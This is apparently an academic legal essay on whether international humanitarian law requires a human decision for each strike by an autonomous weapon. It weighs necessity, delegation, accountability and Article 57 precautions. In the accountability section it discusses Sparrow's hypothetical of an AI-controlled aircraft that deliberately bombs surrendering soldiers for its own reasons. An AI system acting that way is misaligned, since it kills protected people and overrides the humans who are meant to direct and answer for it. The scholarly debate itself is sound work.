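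Most of this example can be resolved without a principle of necessity. If the wound has put the intruder out of the fight, Article 41 forbids the second shot. If he is only pretending to be incapacitated and is reaching for a grenade, the sentry's owner may lawfully have him shot. Article 41 leaves open only whether he may be shot if he is slightly wounded and could still fight, but the guards could easily detain him.

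In a later report on human rights law, Human Rights Watch argues that machines could neither read the human cues that show whether an attack is necessary nor defuse a tense situation. This is a good point about policing, but it applies on a battlefield only if IHL also requires each killing to be necessary.

Saxon makes a more careful case by dividing an attack into tasks. He would let machines gather and combine information, forecast damage, and even help identify people and objects as friendly or enemy. He also sees no need for human involvement in close-quarters combat, where soldiers act on instinct. But where military necessity and humanity conflict, he thinks a human should decide, because necessity is subjective and officers often disagree about it. A commander may also have to look beyond the immediate fight, since a decision that spares lives today can prolong the war. Saxon would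 therefore allow only "co-active" designs, in which people and machines work together and people make the decisions about values.

Saxon's deeper reason is dignity. He argues that reasoning about difficult values is at the core of human identity, so nothing could damage human dignity more than handing this reasoning to machines. Much of the dignity at stake seems to be the commander's own. Someone could accept that officers lose something valuable when they stop thinking about hard choices, and still ask why an enemy soldier is worse off being killed by a machine than by a thoughtful officer.

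The exemption for close-quarters combat is also awkward. A soldier clearing a house may find an enemy asleep, or out of ammunition, three metres away. Unlike a gunner ten kilometres away, he can take that man prisoner, so necessity and humanity conflict more sharply there than almost anywhere else. Saxon leaves the decision to instinct because there is so little time. This may be realistic, but it removes the human from many of the cases where restraint could save an enemy's life.

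### Whether necessity protects a lawful target

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, argues that military necessity has "no independent valence" in judging autonomous weapons or their use, because the law's specific rules already balance necessity against humanity. He accuses Human Rights Watch of mistaking a foundation of the law for one of its rules. An object is a military objective only if destroying it brings a definite military advantage, so he considers a further test of necessity superfluous. He adds that a strike that harms civilians and brings no advantage already breaks the proportionality rule.

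This works for objects and civilians, but it leaves out enemy soldiers, such as one standing alone in a field. Schmitt would presumably appeal to the soldier's status, since he can fight tomorrow even if he is doing nothing today.

Part IX of the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities takes the opposite view, that even against people who have no protection from attack, force must not exceed what is "actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" in the circumstances. The guidance says that this limit creates no general duty to capture, and that soldiers need not take additional risks to capture an armed enemy alive. But it also says that when lethal force is manifestly unnecessary, killing someone or giving him no chance to surrender would defy basic notions of humanity.

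Part IX gives the example of an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and telephones target information to an attacking air force. He is probably participating directly in hostilities, but if the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra danger to themselves or the other diners. The ICRC expects the limit to matter mostly in situations like this, which resemble policing. In large battles between organised armies, it thinks necessity is unlikely to add anything to the specific rules.

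Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, defended a similar duty in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), arguing that attackers must in some circumstances use a less harmful means if it would achieve the same military result without more risk to their own side. Part of his evidence comes from the preparation of the modern rules on weapons. A 1973 report by experts convened by the ICRC stated that soldiers should not injure an enemy if capturing him is enough to put him out of action, or kill him if injuring him is enough. Jean Pictet, a leading ICRC lawyer, had long taught nearly the same formula.

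W. Hays Parks, a retired Marine colonel and former Pentagon lawyer, had already attacked Part IX as "legally incorrect" in the title of an article. He argued that the ICRC had brought police rules into war without support from state practice. Armies ambush supply columns and bomb barracks at night without first considering whether they could arrest the soldiers. Schmitt, replying to Goodman, also denied that IHL contains a general duty to capture. He read the old formula as concerning which weapons cause unnecessary suffering, not whether a soldier may shoot at all. In the clearest cases, though, he seems ready to reach Goodman's result on the different ground that an enemy who is completely at his opponents' mercy may already be in their power, and so *hors de combat*, before he is physically restrained.

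Israel's Supreme Court gave the ICRC's view some support in 2006, when it held that the army may not kill a civilian taking part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means such as arrest. But the court relied partly on Israeli domestic law, and it was considering civilians, often in territory that Israel occupied. Parks and Schmitt seem to describe more accurately what states have accepted about soldiers in battle. No article of Additional Protocol I obliges an attacker to capture an able-bodied enemy who has not surrendered, and the St Petersburg Declaration's passage about disabling men explains a ban on a type of bullet. Still, the duty Goodman argues for is narrow enough that most armies could accept it without fighting very differently.

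### A driver on the road

Suppose the rocket launcher's driver is walking alone along a country road to fetch water. He is in uniform and unarmed, and he doesn't know that the front has moved past him. A munition overhead can kill him now, or six enemy soldiers in a barn by the road could step out and capture him. No civilians are nearby, so proportionality is not at issue.

| Situation | If the specific rules already settle necessity | If necessity is a separate limit |
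|---|---|---|
| The patrol can take him at no extra risk | The attacker may kill him | The attacker must give him a chance to surrender |
| Enemy riflemen may be hiding in the wood behind him | The attacker may kill him | The attacker may kill him |
| He is asleep in a barracks far behind his own lines | The attacker may kill him | The attacker may kill him |
| He has seen the patrol and put his hands up | The attacker may not kill him | The attacker may not kill him |

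The two views lead to different results only when the attacker could safely capture the target. On Schmitt's view, a munition that recognised the driver's uniform and checked that he was neither surrendering nor wounded would have checked everything a human attacker must check. On this view, the principle of necessity gives Asaro no argument that he did not already have from the principle of distinction.

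A person might still have let the driver live. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves recalls seeing, through a telescopic sight, a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired. On the usual view, both men acted lawfully. Using a munition instead of a soldier removes the chance of such mercy. That is a real loss, but the law leaves this kind of mercy to each soldier's discretion. Human Rights Watch itself lists compassion among the non-legal safeguards for civilians.

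In the ICRC's view, attackers should exercise restraint case by case. Before killing the driver, somebody has to find out whether a patrol is close enough to capture him, whether other enemies are nearby, and whether taking a prisoner would reveal the patrol's position. A munition's camera would show almost none of this, and it might not even show the patrol, which is inside the barn.

This is the best support that necessity can give Asaro's conclusion, but it does not establish it. Most of those questions are factual. The army could send the munition the positions of its own patrols and program it to hold fire and alert any patrol within a kilometre. The remaining question of value is how much extra danger the patrol should accept for the driver's sake. The ICRC's answer is roughly none, so this question is smaller than the question of value in proportionality. A rule that requires restraint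 in each case therefore does not by itself require a human to make the decision.

The ICRC's view could make some unmanned weapons harder to justify, because using a machine can remove the danger that often leads soldiers to shoot rather than capture. As Saxon notes, a machine that doesn't have to protect itself can wait, or use less force. Ukrainian drone operators have guided surrendering Russian soldiers towards captivity, so soldiers don't always have to approach an armed man before he gives up. If an army could capture the driver this way but chooses to send a device that can only explode, it can't justify killing him on the grounds that the device had no other option.

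### Judging necessity when choosing the mission

Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that commanders judge necessity when they choose the mission. An officer who sends munitions to hunt military drivers knows that the launchers depend on those drivers for rockets that week. Someone watching one man on a screen may know much less. Saxon's point about looking beyond the immediate fight supports this answer, because the people who can see the wider war are usually those planning the operation.

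Saxon quotes William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, who thinks a planner can sometimes establish beforehand that the programmed attacks will comply with the law "in all foreseeable circumstances". The planner chooses the search area, the munitions, and how good the target recognition must be. Saxon accepts that this could be enough in a sparsely populated or exclusively military area. He argues that elsewhere nobody can foresee everything that happens once the weapon reaches the battle, and that the software determines by default whatever the planner left out.

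How much this matters for necessity depends on whether the driver is entitled to be captured rather than killed. If he isn't, little that happens on the road matters apart from surrender or injury, which distinction already covers. An exception would be a ceasefire that begins while the munition is still searching for a target. If he is, a patrol may reach the barn after the launch and make capture possible. But the commander decides where his patrols go, so he can keep them and the munitions on different roads, or recall the munitions when he sends soldiers in. The Lieber Code took much the same approach to a similar problem. It forbade firing on enemy sentries except to drive them back or under a positive order, which could be "special or general", so an officer could lift the protection for a whole class of men in advance.

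Saxon also fears that once autonomous weapons are the default, officers will not develop the judgement that commanders now gain through training and experience. He gives the example of an armed group that is mistreating prisoners. He grants that concern for dignity might even demand the use of autonomous weapons if they could overpower the group faster and more accurately than soldiers, but a commander needs that judgement to recognise such a situation. His fear seems plausible, and it would weaken the reply that commanders can judge necessity at the planning stage. An army could respond by having officers plan and lead enough operations without autonomous weapons to stay in practice, which would not require anyone to approve each strike.

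## Whether a weapon can be a decision-maker in law

Asaro's argument also depends on the claim that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon hands over the decision to kill. He thinks nobody may hand such a decision to something that can't answer for it. His opponents reply that the commander hands nothing over, because a weapon can't make decisions.

### One premise, two conclusions

Both sides agree that IHL binds people, not weapons. It also binds states and armed groups, but the ICRC points out that these are abstract entities that can comply only through what people decide and do.

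The US Department of Defense starts from the same premise in its 2015 Law of War Manual, which *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes as authoritative legal guidance for the department's personnel. According to the manual, the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, and an inanimate object can't have obligations. The department infers that the law doesn't require weapons to make legal determinations, even if their sensors and software can establish facts. On this view, a munition doesn't break the rules by being unable to judge proportionality, just as a rifle doesn't. The person using the munition must comply with the rules, and the department adds that this person's duty to take precautions may be more significant when the weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions.

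The ICRC appears to draw the opposite conclusion. It argues that because only humans have duties under IHL, they must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and can't delegate this to a machine process.

Neither conclusion excuses the commander, but they differ on what he must have determined himself. The premise that the law binds only people can't settle that. A speed limit binds only drivers, yet a driver may let the cruise control hold the speed as long as the car stays under the limit. A law that requires doctors to examine patients before prescribing a drug also binds only people, but a doctor breaks it if she relies on a machine's assessment instead, even if the prescription turns out to be right.

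The targeting rules contain both kinds of duty. The ban on attacking civilians is more like the speed limit. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is more like the examination, because the commander has to take certain steps, although he may use instruments to take them. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out "certain technical tasks", but it reserves for humans the judgements of whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. So the American premise is sound, but it doesn't show that the commander may leave these judgements to software.

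### Tool or delegate

Schmitt opens his reply to Human Rights Watch with Seneca's remark that a sword is a tool in the killer's hands, not a killer. He argues that even a fully autonomous weapon is never completely free of human involvement, because someone has to program it to work within set parameters. He expects such weapons to attack only targets that meet preset criteria, within an area chosen by people. He accepts that they may malfunction, as a missile does when it loses its guidance, but regards the idea that they will take on a life of their own as a Hollywood invention.

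Asaro, by contrast, treats the weapon more like a subordinate. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis from Lancaster, similarly describes autonomous weapons as both weapons and fighters, acting under rules written for humans. That doesn't fit their legal status, though it may fairly describe what they do in combat. Combatants have privileges as well as duties. An enemy that captures them must treat them as prisoners of war and may not prosecute them for lawful killings, and no state would claim this treatment for a munition that landed without exploding.

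On this point the ICRC agrees with Schmitt. It notes that some proponents of autonomous weapons say the weapons make a "decision", and answers that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. For an example of such language, Schmitt quotes the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, on "decisions delegated to the computer". Engineers say a device makes a "decision" whenever it does one thing rather than another. In that sense a thermostat decides to switch on the heating, but this doesn't give it any authority.

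If a weapon can't make a decision, there is no need to forbid people from delegating one to it. The ICRC's rule against such delegation makes better sense as a duty not to skip the legal judgement on the assumption that the machine will make it. Asaro could similarly restate his premise to say that an attack requires a decision by a responsible person. If the commander hasn't judged a strike, nobody has, because the munition can't.

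This version of the argument seems stronger than the original because it works even if Schmitt is right that weapons are tools. But Asaro still has to show that the commander hadn't already judged the strike when he activated the munition, which is a question about timing rather than about what a weapon is.

The law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti base their argument in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016) on administrative law, the law on how officials use public power. In many countries, an official with discretion must exercise it and may not follow a rigid policy that ignores individual cases. A licensing officer who rejects every applicant under 25 without reading the forms acts unlawfully, even if most of the rejections were justified. They argue that armed forces owe a similar duty to the people whose lives they may take, and that using autonomous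 weapons breaches it because the decision is fixed beforehand.

The analogy identifies a wrong that doesn't depend on treating the weapon as an agent. It is less clear that the duty exists in war. Officials owe it to the people they govern, and enemy soldiers are not among them. An army that tells its gunners to fire on every vehicle of a certain type also applies a rigid policy, but few lawyers would call this unlawful if the vehicles were all military.

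### A missile, a dog and a soldier

People who say an autonomous weapon is more than a tool usually point to one of three features: it picks its own target, it may have to choose between rules, or its user can't fully predict what it will do. These features also occur in other cases, which can show whether any of them turns a tool into a delegate.

| | Picks the particular target | Interprets rules | Can surprise its user | Has duties under the law |
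|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile locked on to a launcher | No | No | Mainly by malfunctioning | No |
| Guard dog | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Subordinate soldier | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Munition that searches a district for launchers | Yes | Not if it only matches a target profile | Yes | No |

A pilot who locks a missile on to the rocket launcher has picked the target himself, and Schmitt and the ICRC both exclude such missiles from the class of autonomous weapons. But there are borderline cases, some of them old. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions was "Fido", a Second World War torpedo that aircraft dropped into the sea and that homed in on sound. An airman who dropped it after seeing a submarine dive had chosen that submarine, but the torpedo might follow a louder one nearby. An anti-radiation missile, which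 flies towards radar emissions, counts as autonomous under the broad definition in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, yet a pilot can fire it at a radar he has already located.

Target selection also happens in several stages rather than in one act. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes these stages as progressively narrowing a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria. In the case of the launcher, the general's staff might decide that rocket launchers matter more this week than supply lorries. The commander then selects the district and the hour, and the munition's software narrows the candidates to the final target. How much the weapon "chooses" is therefore a matter of degree.

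Even making the final choice of who is harmed doesn't make something a delegate. A watchman who lets a guard dog loose in a depot at night doesn't know whom it will bite, and the dog picks the person. Nobody concludes that he has given the dog his authority to protect the depot. In many legal systems the dog's keeper has to pay for the injury, sometimes even if he was careful.

The ability to choose between rules is a better test of a decision-maker. A soldier with orders to hold a bridge has to work out whether the man walking towards him is a threat, a deserter or a farmer, and so which rule applies. A guard dog can't make an exception for a child who has climbed the fence to fetch a ball, and neither can a munition that matches a target profile. But the munition applies a rule that a person selected, and that person can explain what they took to be lawful and why.

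Suppose instead that a commander sends out drones controlled by a large language model and instructs them to keep the enemy off the bridge and obey the law of war. The software would have to determine whether a man with a crate is directly participating in hostilities, and no human would have determined this even for people like him in general. The commander has delegated a legal judgement, in the everyday sense of "delegated".

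This is the case in which the American and ICRC conclusions actually differ. The commander could say that he had tested the software thoroughly, expected it to classify people correctly, and so used it in compliance with the law. The manual's premise doesn't rule this out. The ICRC would reply that he never determined which people he was entitled to attack. The ICRC's answer is more convincing if the commander can't explain what the software will treat as participation, because his only reason for expecting the attack to be lawful would then be that earlier ones had been.

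Unpredictability is the weakest of the three candidates. In 1944 and 1945 Japan released thousands of balloons carrying bombs, which drifted across the Pacific towards North America. Their landing places were unpredictable, but nobody thinks the balloons chose them. The ICRC treats unpredictability as a defect of the weapon. If users can't understand or predict what a weapon will do, using it amounts to "blind firing", and a weapon that they can't direct at a specific military objective is unlawful by nature. The ICRC thinks this probably covers swarms whose joint behaviour emerges only as they operate, and it is particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation.

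A soldier can also surprise his commander, and may do so more often than a well-tested munition. The law accepts this because he has duties of his own. He must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and a court can punish him if he obeys it. Heyns (2017) writes that robots' autonomy isn't comparable to the autonomy that people often see as the basis of moral agency.

So under present law an autonomous weapon is a tool, though its user knows less than usual about what it will hit. The user therefore does not give the weapon his authority, but he may still have used that authority carelessly.

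### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Five years before Asaro's paper, Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon did. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and has not malfunctioned.

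Sparrow considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmer may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns will act in ways its programmer didn't design. The commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have predicted it. The machine carried out the attack, but punishing it makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that it seems unfair to blame their officers for everything they do, but not responsible enough to take the blame themselves.

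His aircraft is much more like a disobedient soldier than like a munition that matches shapes and heat signatures. For munitions of that kind, Schmitt identifies many people who can be held responsible. A person who programs a weapon to carry out attacks that are war crimes is accountable for them. An operator who releases a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who orders the attack commits the same crime, and one who knows about it and does nothing is also criminally responsible. The 2023 US directive assigns duties to those who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" the weapons. Cherry (2021) concludes that existing law, together with responsible state policy and practice, provides enough command and control for militaries to use the weapons responsibly.

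These replies deal with malice and recklessness. But suppose the commander tested the munition, checked that the street was empty and chose a quiet hour. The munition then hit a school bus because of a flaw that nobody could have foreseen. War crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness, so probably nobody is guilty of one.

This gap already exists where humans make every decision. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional. Requiring human approval for each strike would not have helped, since humans had approved this one.

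Autonomous weapons could still widen the gap, because several people might each be a little careless without any of them being reckless. The programmer may rely on the testers to find his mistakes, the testers may expect commanders to use the weapon only in simple surroundings, and the commander may assume that a weapon the army issued to him works.

Command responsibility is the usual answer, but in the strict sense it makes a commander liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that his *subordinates* commit. A munition can't commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for which he could be liable. Extending the doctrine to munitions by analogy means treating the munition as an agent, which defenders of the weapons deny it is. It is more consistent to hold the commander liable as a superior only for the humans under him, and directly responsible for the weapon as the person who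 used it, with no excuse that an artillery officer wouldn't have.

State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands. Releasing a munition is such an act. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023), Magdalena Pacholska defends relying on state responsibility for autonomous weapons. Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations even when nobody acted wilfully.

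In practice, victims seldom have a court where they can sue a foreign state, and a state owes nothing under Article 91 for an accident that broke no rule. Sparrow could also rightly object that compensation from a state isn't the same as someone answering for a death, but that is an ethical objection. No article of the Protocol makes an attack unlawful because it would be hard to convict anyone if it went wrong. The responsibility gap therefore seems to be a better argument for new liability rules, and for keeping records of who tested and approved what, than for the claim that IHL already requires a human decision on each strike.

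### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all. They intend this objection to hold even if machines never made a mistake and someone was always accountable for what they did.

Purves and colleagues give the example of a soldier who is a sociopath. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he doesn't treat the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it. He complies fully with the laws of war. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to fight if an equally effective soldier with a conscience was available. Purves and colleagues think this unease is justified and applies to autonomous weapons too, since these can't take anyone's death as a reason for or against anything.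 They present this as a reason against the weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh, such as a large reduction in wrongful deaths.

A defender of the weapons can reply that tools never act for reasons, that nobody objects to bullets on this ground, and that the reasons that matter are the commander's. This reply is strong when the commander knows whom the weapon will kill. It is weaker when a munition spends an hour searching for a type of launcher, because the commander had a reason to destroy such launchers but none that concerned the particular crew it found. But a gunner who shells a grid reference also has no reason that concerns any particular person.

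The argument is much weaker as a reading of IHL, since the targeting rules don't seem to require any particular state of mind. It would be strange if the law allowed a sniper who shoots only lawful targets, but out of hatred, and prohibited a munition because it has no reasons.

### The human in the argument

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks that arguments of this sort go wrong at an earlier step. He finds that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons includes the idea that killing by machine is unacceptable because machines aren't human. Some critics say that a decision to kill is legitimate only if the combatant suffers psychologically and risks his own life. Others say that machines will never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and can't feel compassion. In Heller's view, both groups rely on an unrealistic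 picture of the human soldier as someone who reflects calmly and feels for his victims, when real soldiers are frightened, tired and subject to bias. He adds that anyone who counts the enemies soldiers spare out of compassion must also count the civilians they kill on purpose.

This is a fair criticism of any argument that compares the best human with an ordinary machine. It also seems right about Purves and colleagues' example, because real armies don't select recruits by whether they act for the right reasons.

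Schwarz and Renic (2025) criticized Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium on his article. Two years earlier, they had argued in *Crimes of Dispassion* that the danger lies in making killing systematic, which turns targets into objects and erodes the moral agency of the people who operate the system. Their argument concerns what an institution does to soldiers, so it doesn't depend on soldiers being especially thoughtful.

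Heller's criticism doesn't refute Asaro's premise about authority either, because the premise requires only that soldiers be responsible, not that they be wise or kind. A soldier who panics and shoots a prisoner has judged badly, but he had a duty not to shoot, and a court can ask him why he did. The problem with the premise, as already described, is that using a weapon doesn't transfer authority to it.

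### Machines that can't decline to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow IHL as well as soldiers do, or better. Their objection rests on the fact that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. A human can therefore always decline, out of pity, on principle or on a whim, but a machine that attacks whatever matches its target profile can't.

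Shany and Shereshevsky's main example, taken from the political theorist Michael Walzer, resembles Graves's story of the bathing soldier. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't shoot an enemy who was running along the top of a trench, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked like a fellow creature and not like a "Fascist". Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, so they don't have to explain away soldiers' anger and cruelty, as writers who use such stories to argue that war needs compassion do. As long as a human can still decline to attack, neither attacker nor target has to believe that the outcome is fixed, and Shany and Shereshevsky regard this openness as part of human dignity. They also fear that machines would use all the force the law permits, against every lawful target, all the time, where humans use it selectively.

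They concede that if the weapons dramatically reduced suffering, that could outweigh the argument. They also concede that the argument would be weaker if engineers designed weapons to hold fire in some cases where the law allowed an attack, but they see few signs that states plan to do this.

That last point may concede more than they intend. A commander can hold back without a machine that imitates mercy. He can set the munition to ignore single vehicles, to stop after one strike, or to attack nothing within a kilometre of the town, and he can decide not to launch it. He then uses less force than IHL permits, as the law leaves him free to do. He can't spare the man with the trousers, because he will never see him. But an artillery officer who shells the trench from ten kilometres away won't see him either, so if losing that choice made a weapon unacceptable, the same objection would apply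 to much of the killing in modern war.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the permission alone. Someone who is free not to do something usually has no duty to keep that freedom until the last moment. A landlord who may raise the rent but doesn't have to, for example, can sign a lease under which it rises every January. Killing is far more serious than raising the rent, which may be a good reason for a special rule, but somebody would have to make that rule or show that existing law contains it.

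Shany and Shereshevsky think it is difficult to claim that existing IHL prohibits autonomous weapons. One possible basis for a prohibition is the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899 that invokes "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. Schmitt considers the clause a failsafe that now rarely applies, because treaties cover so much. Shany and Shereshevsky worry that if lawyers may derive new duties from the general principle of humanity, others may derive new permissions from the general principle of military necessity, which could leave civilians worse off. They would prefer states to agree on a specific rule.

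Failing that, they turn to human rights law. IHL normally takes priority over it in war, but they argue that human rights law can apply here because IHL does not address whether a human must control the weapon, just as it barely addresses data protection. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. It said states should not develop or use them unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right and with other international law.

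Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that the committee raised those questions without answering them, and they accept that better compliance with IHL might justify an exception. The comparison with data protection is doubtful in any case, because IHL barely regulates personal data but sets detailed rules on whom an attacker may kill and with what precautions. A treaty that sets such rules without specifying who must make the final choice may have left that for states to decide.

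## When the human decision must be made

Even if a human has to judge whether each strike is lawful, he may not have to do so just before the strike. On the middle position, he can make that judgement when he activates the weapon, and one judgement can cover many strikes. If a commander releases two munitions over a road that only enemy launchers use at night, and each munition destroys a launcher, one judgement covers both strikes. Under Asaro's "each and every case" standard, the commander would have to make two judgements, one about each particular vehicle.

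The ICRC holds a strict version of the middle position, and Schmitt and Thurnher's preset limits on civilian harm fit a looser one. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, would leave more to the machine. He denies that targeting decisions involve subjective value judgements that a machine couldn't make, so he thinks a weapon might one day perceive the relevant facts and apply IHL to them. But people would still set the parameters for its attacks and would have to keep it constantly updated on the military advantage of its targets. He also sees a benefit in the delay between the human's decision and the strike, because a robot can wait to fire until the last moment, when the target's status is clearest.

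Others object to the delay between the human decision and the use of force. Heyns describes people who use autonomous weapons as "psychologically" as well as physically absent, because nobody on the spot decides to open fire. SIPRI (2020), working with the ICRC, warned that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. How much distance the law allows depends mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

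### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 contains duties to verify targets, choose suitable means, and cancel or suspend unlawful attacks, along with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Attackers must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit, and choose the objective that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar military advantage. Only the duties to verify, to choose suitable means and to refrain from launching a disproportionate attack fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

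When states negotiated the Protocol, they disagreed about which ranks the phrase "plan or decide" should cover. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, recounts that the Swiss delegation thought it could burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to the high command. Austria, Sweden and others had similar worries. But most delegations wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where a low-ranking officer may have to decide. The word "plan" supports the middle position, because planners may finish their work days before an attack.

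The duty to verify requires the commander to do everything feasible, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. Before releasing the munitions, he might study drone footage of the road and find out what vehicles the farmers nearby drive. The ICRC says he must keep this information up to date until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

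The duty to choose suitable means may be the most demanding for users of autonomous weapons. Suppose the commander also has a remotely piloted drone that could do the same job, and its pilot would notice a bus turning onto the road. The ICRC argues that he can't excuse hitting the bus with an autonomous munition on the grounds that nobody could intervene after its release, because he could have used the drone. If he has only autonomous munitions, he may still have to choose one he can call off over one he can't. A self-deactivation mechanism doesn't by itself satisfy the duty. This seems right, and it means that Article 57 can require human supervision of a particular attack, when supervision is feasible and would protect civilians, without requiring it for every attack.

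Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts infer a broader requirement from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, which is that somebody must supervise an autonomous weapon throughout and be able to stop it. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, similarly notes that people may need to intervene during the operation to make up for shortcomings in the weapon's development or activation. Opponents answer that this reading might make even "fire and forget" missiles unlawful, since nobody can recall them. They add that a supervisor may be of little use in fighting at machine speed, and that automated air defences may sometimes be better able than people to take precautions.

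The opponents are right that Article 57 can't require every attack to be recallable, since nobody can call back a shell. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only if it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful, and a gunner can learn little in the forty seconds his shell is in the air. A munition that searches for three hours is different, because a great deal can change in that time and the commander may well hear about it. If he could have kept a radio link to the munition and chose not to, he has made it impossible to act on what he learns.

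### Whether the analysis has to be human

Jensen denies that any of these duties requires human judgement in targeting. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis that somebody or something must complete, and that autonomous weapons may one day complete it at least as well as people do. He wants the standard to be the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best *humanly* possible. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control is not in itself an aim of the existing treaties, only a means of carrying out their principles.

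Jensen borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target that a targeting cell has selected and a lawyer has reviewed. Bad weather keeps him from seeing the target properly, so he relies on his briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. He never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law himself. Attacks like this are routine, so the law can't require the last person in the chain to always make the legal judgement.

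But in Ekelhof's example people did judge the target, earlier and elsewhere. The example therefore supports judging targets in advance more than leaving the judgement to a machine. The pilot's superiors had also chosen a particular target for him to attack, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon often has no such target.

Jensen's other main argument is that the law doesn't require human control because states disagree about whether it does. The disagreement does make it hard to claim that states have accepted the requirement, but some of them may be wrong about what a treaty means. Jensen's argument from the text is stronger, since the text never mentions human judgement. But he weakens his case by counting the weapon itself among those who carry out attacks and are responsible for taking precautions. The duties fall on people, so a machine's analysis matters only because a person relied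 on it, and we must still ask whether that person had done everything feasible before relying on it.

Jensen's view may be stricter about simple weapons than the ICRC's. He says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence it receives or gathers itself. It must also choose correctly between military objectives, which he thinks inherently requires judgement. A munition that only matches radar signals to a target profile can't weigh one objective against another. The ICRC's view could still allow it in a suitable place, because the user weighs the objectives beforehand.

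### When an attack begins

Most of the targeting rules regulate "attacks", so the deadline for human judgment depends partly on when an attack begins. Article 49 defines attacks but doesn't specify when they start or finish. Boulanin and colleagues suggest two ways to settle this.

An attack could begin when somebody is directly endangered. For a mine, that might be when a soldier lays it or only when a vehicle approaches. For an autonomous munition, it might be when the munition selects a target, when it identifies a possible target, or as soon as it starts searching, since everyone in the area is then at some risk.

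Alternatively, an attack could begin with the human act that sets the violence in motion. The 1996 protocol on mines lends some support to this view, because its ban on indiscriminate use applies to any *placement* of a mine. Activation is the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon. Boulanin and colleagues see a possible exception for munitions activated far away that start searching only when they arrive. The United States went further in 2019 and told the Geneva expert group that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. That seems plausible for a ship's defensive gun that a sailor switches on when the sky is empty.

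The ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack but holds that all of these attacks begin when the weapon is activated. Its main reason is that humans must make the legal assessments and can do so only before activation, because the weapon needs no human afterwards. This reasoning would be circular if used to show that humans must make the assessments, since it assumes that they must. The rule also has strange results. If a crew switches on a ship's gun on Monday and leaves it on for a week, its attack on a missile that arrives on Friday began on Monday, perhaps before the enemy had loaded the missile. Still, the rule has the practical advantage of preventing a commander from claiming that an attacker's duties never applied to him because he hadn't yet attacked anyone when he released the munition.

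Sari argues that, at activation, the user can neither fully discharge the duty to verify a target nor complete a proportionality assessment. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. The last part must wait until the munition has found something. The proportionality assessment must also wait, because the proportionality rule presupposes that the target is a military objective.

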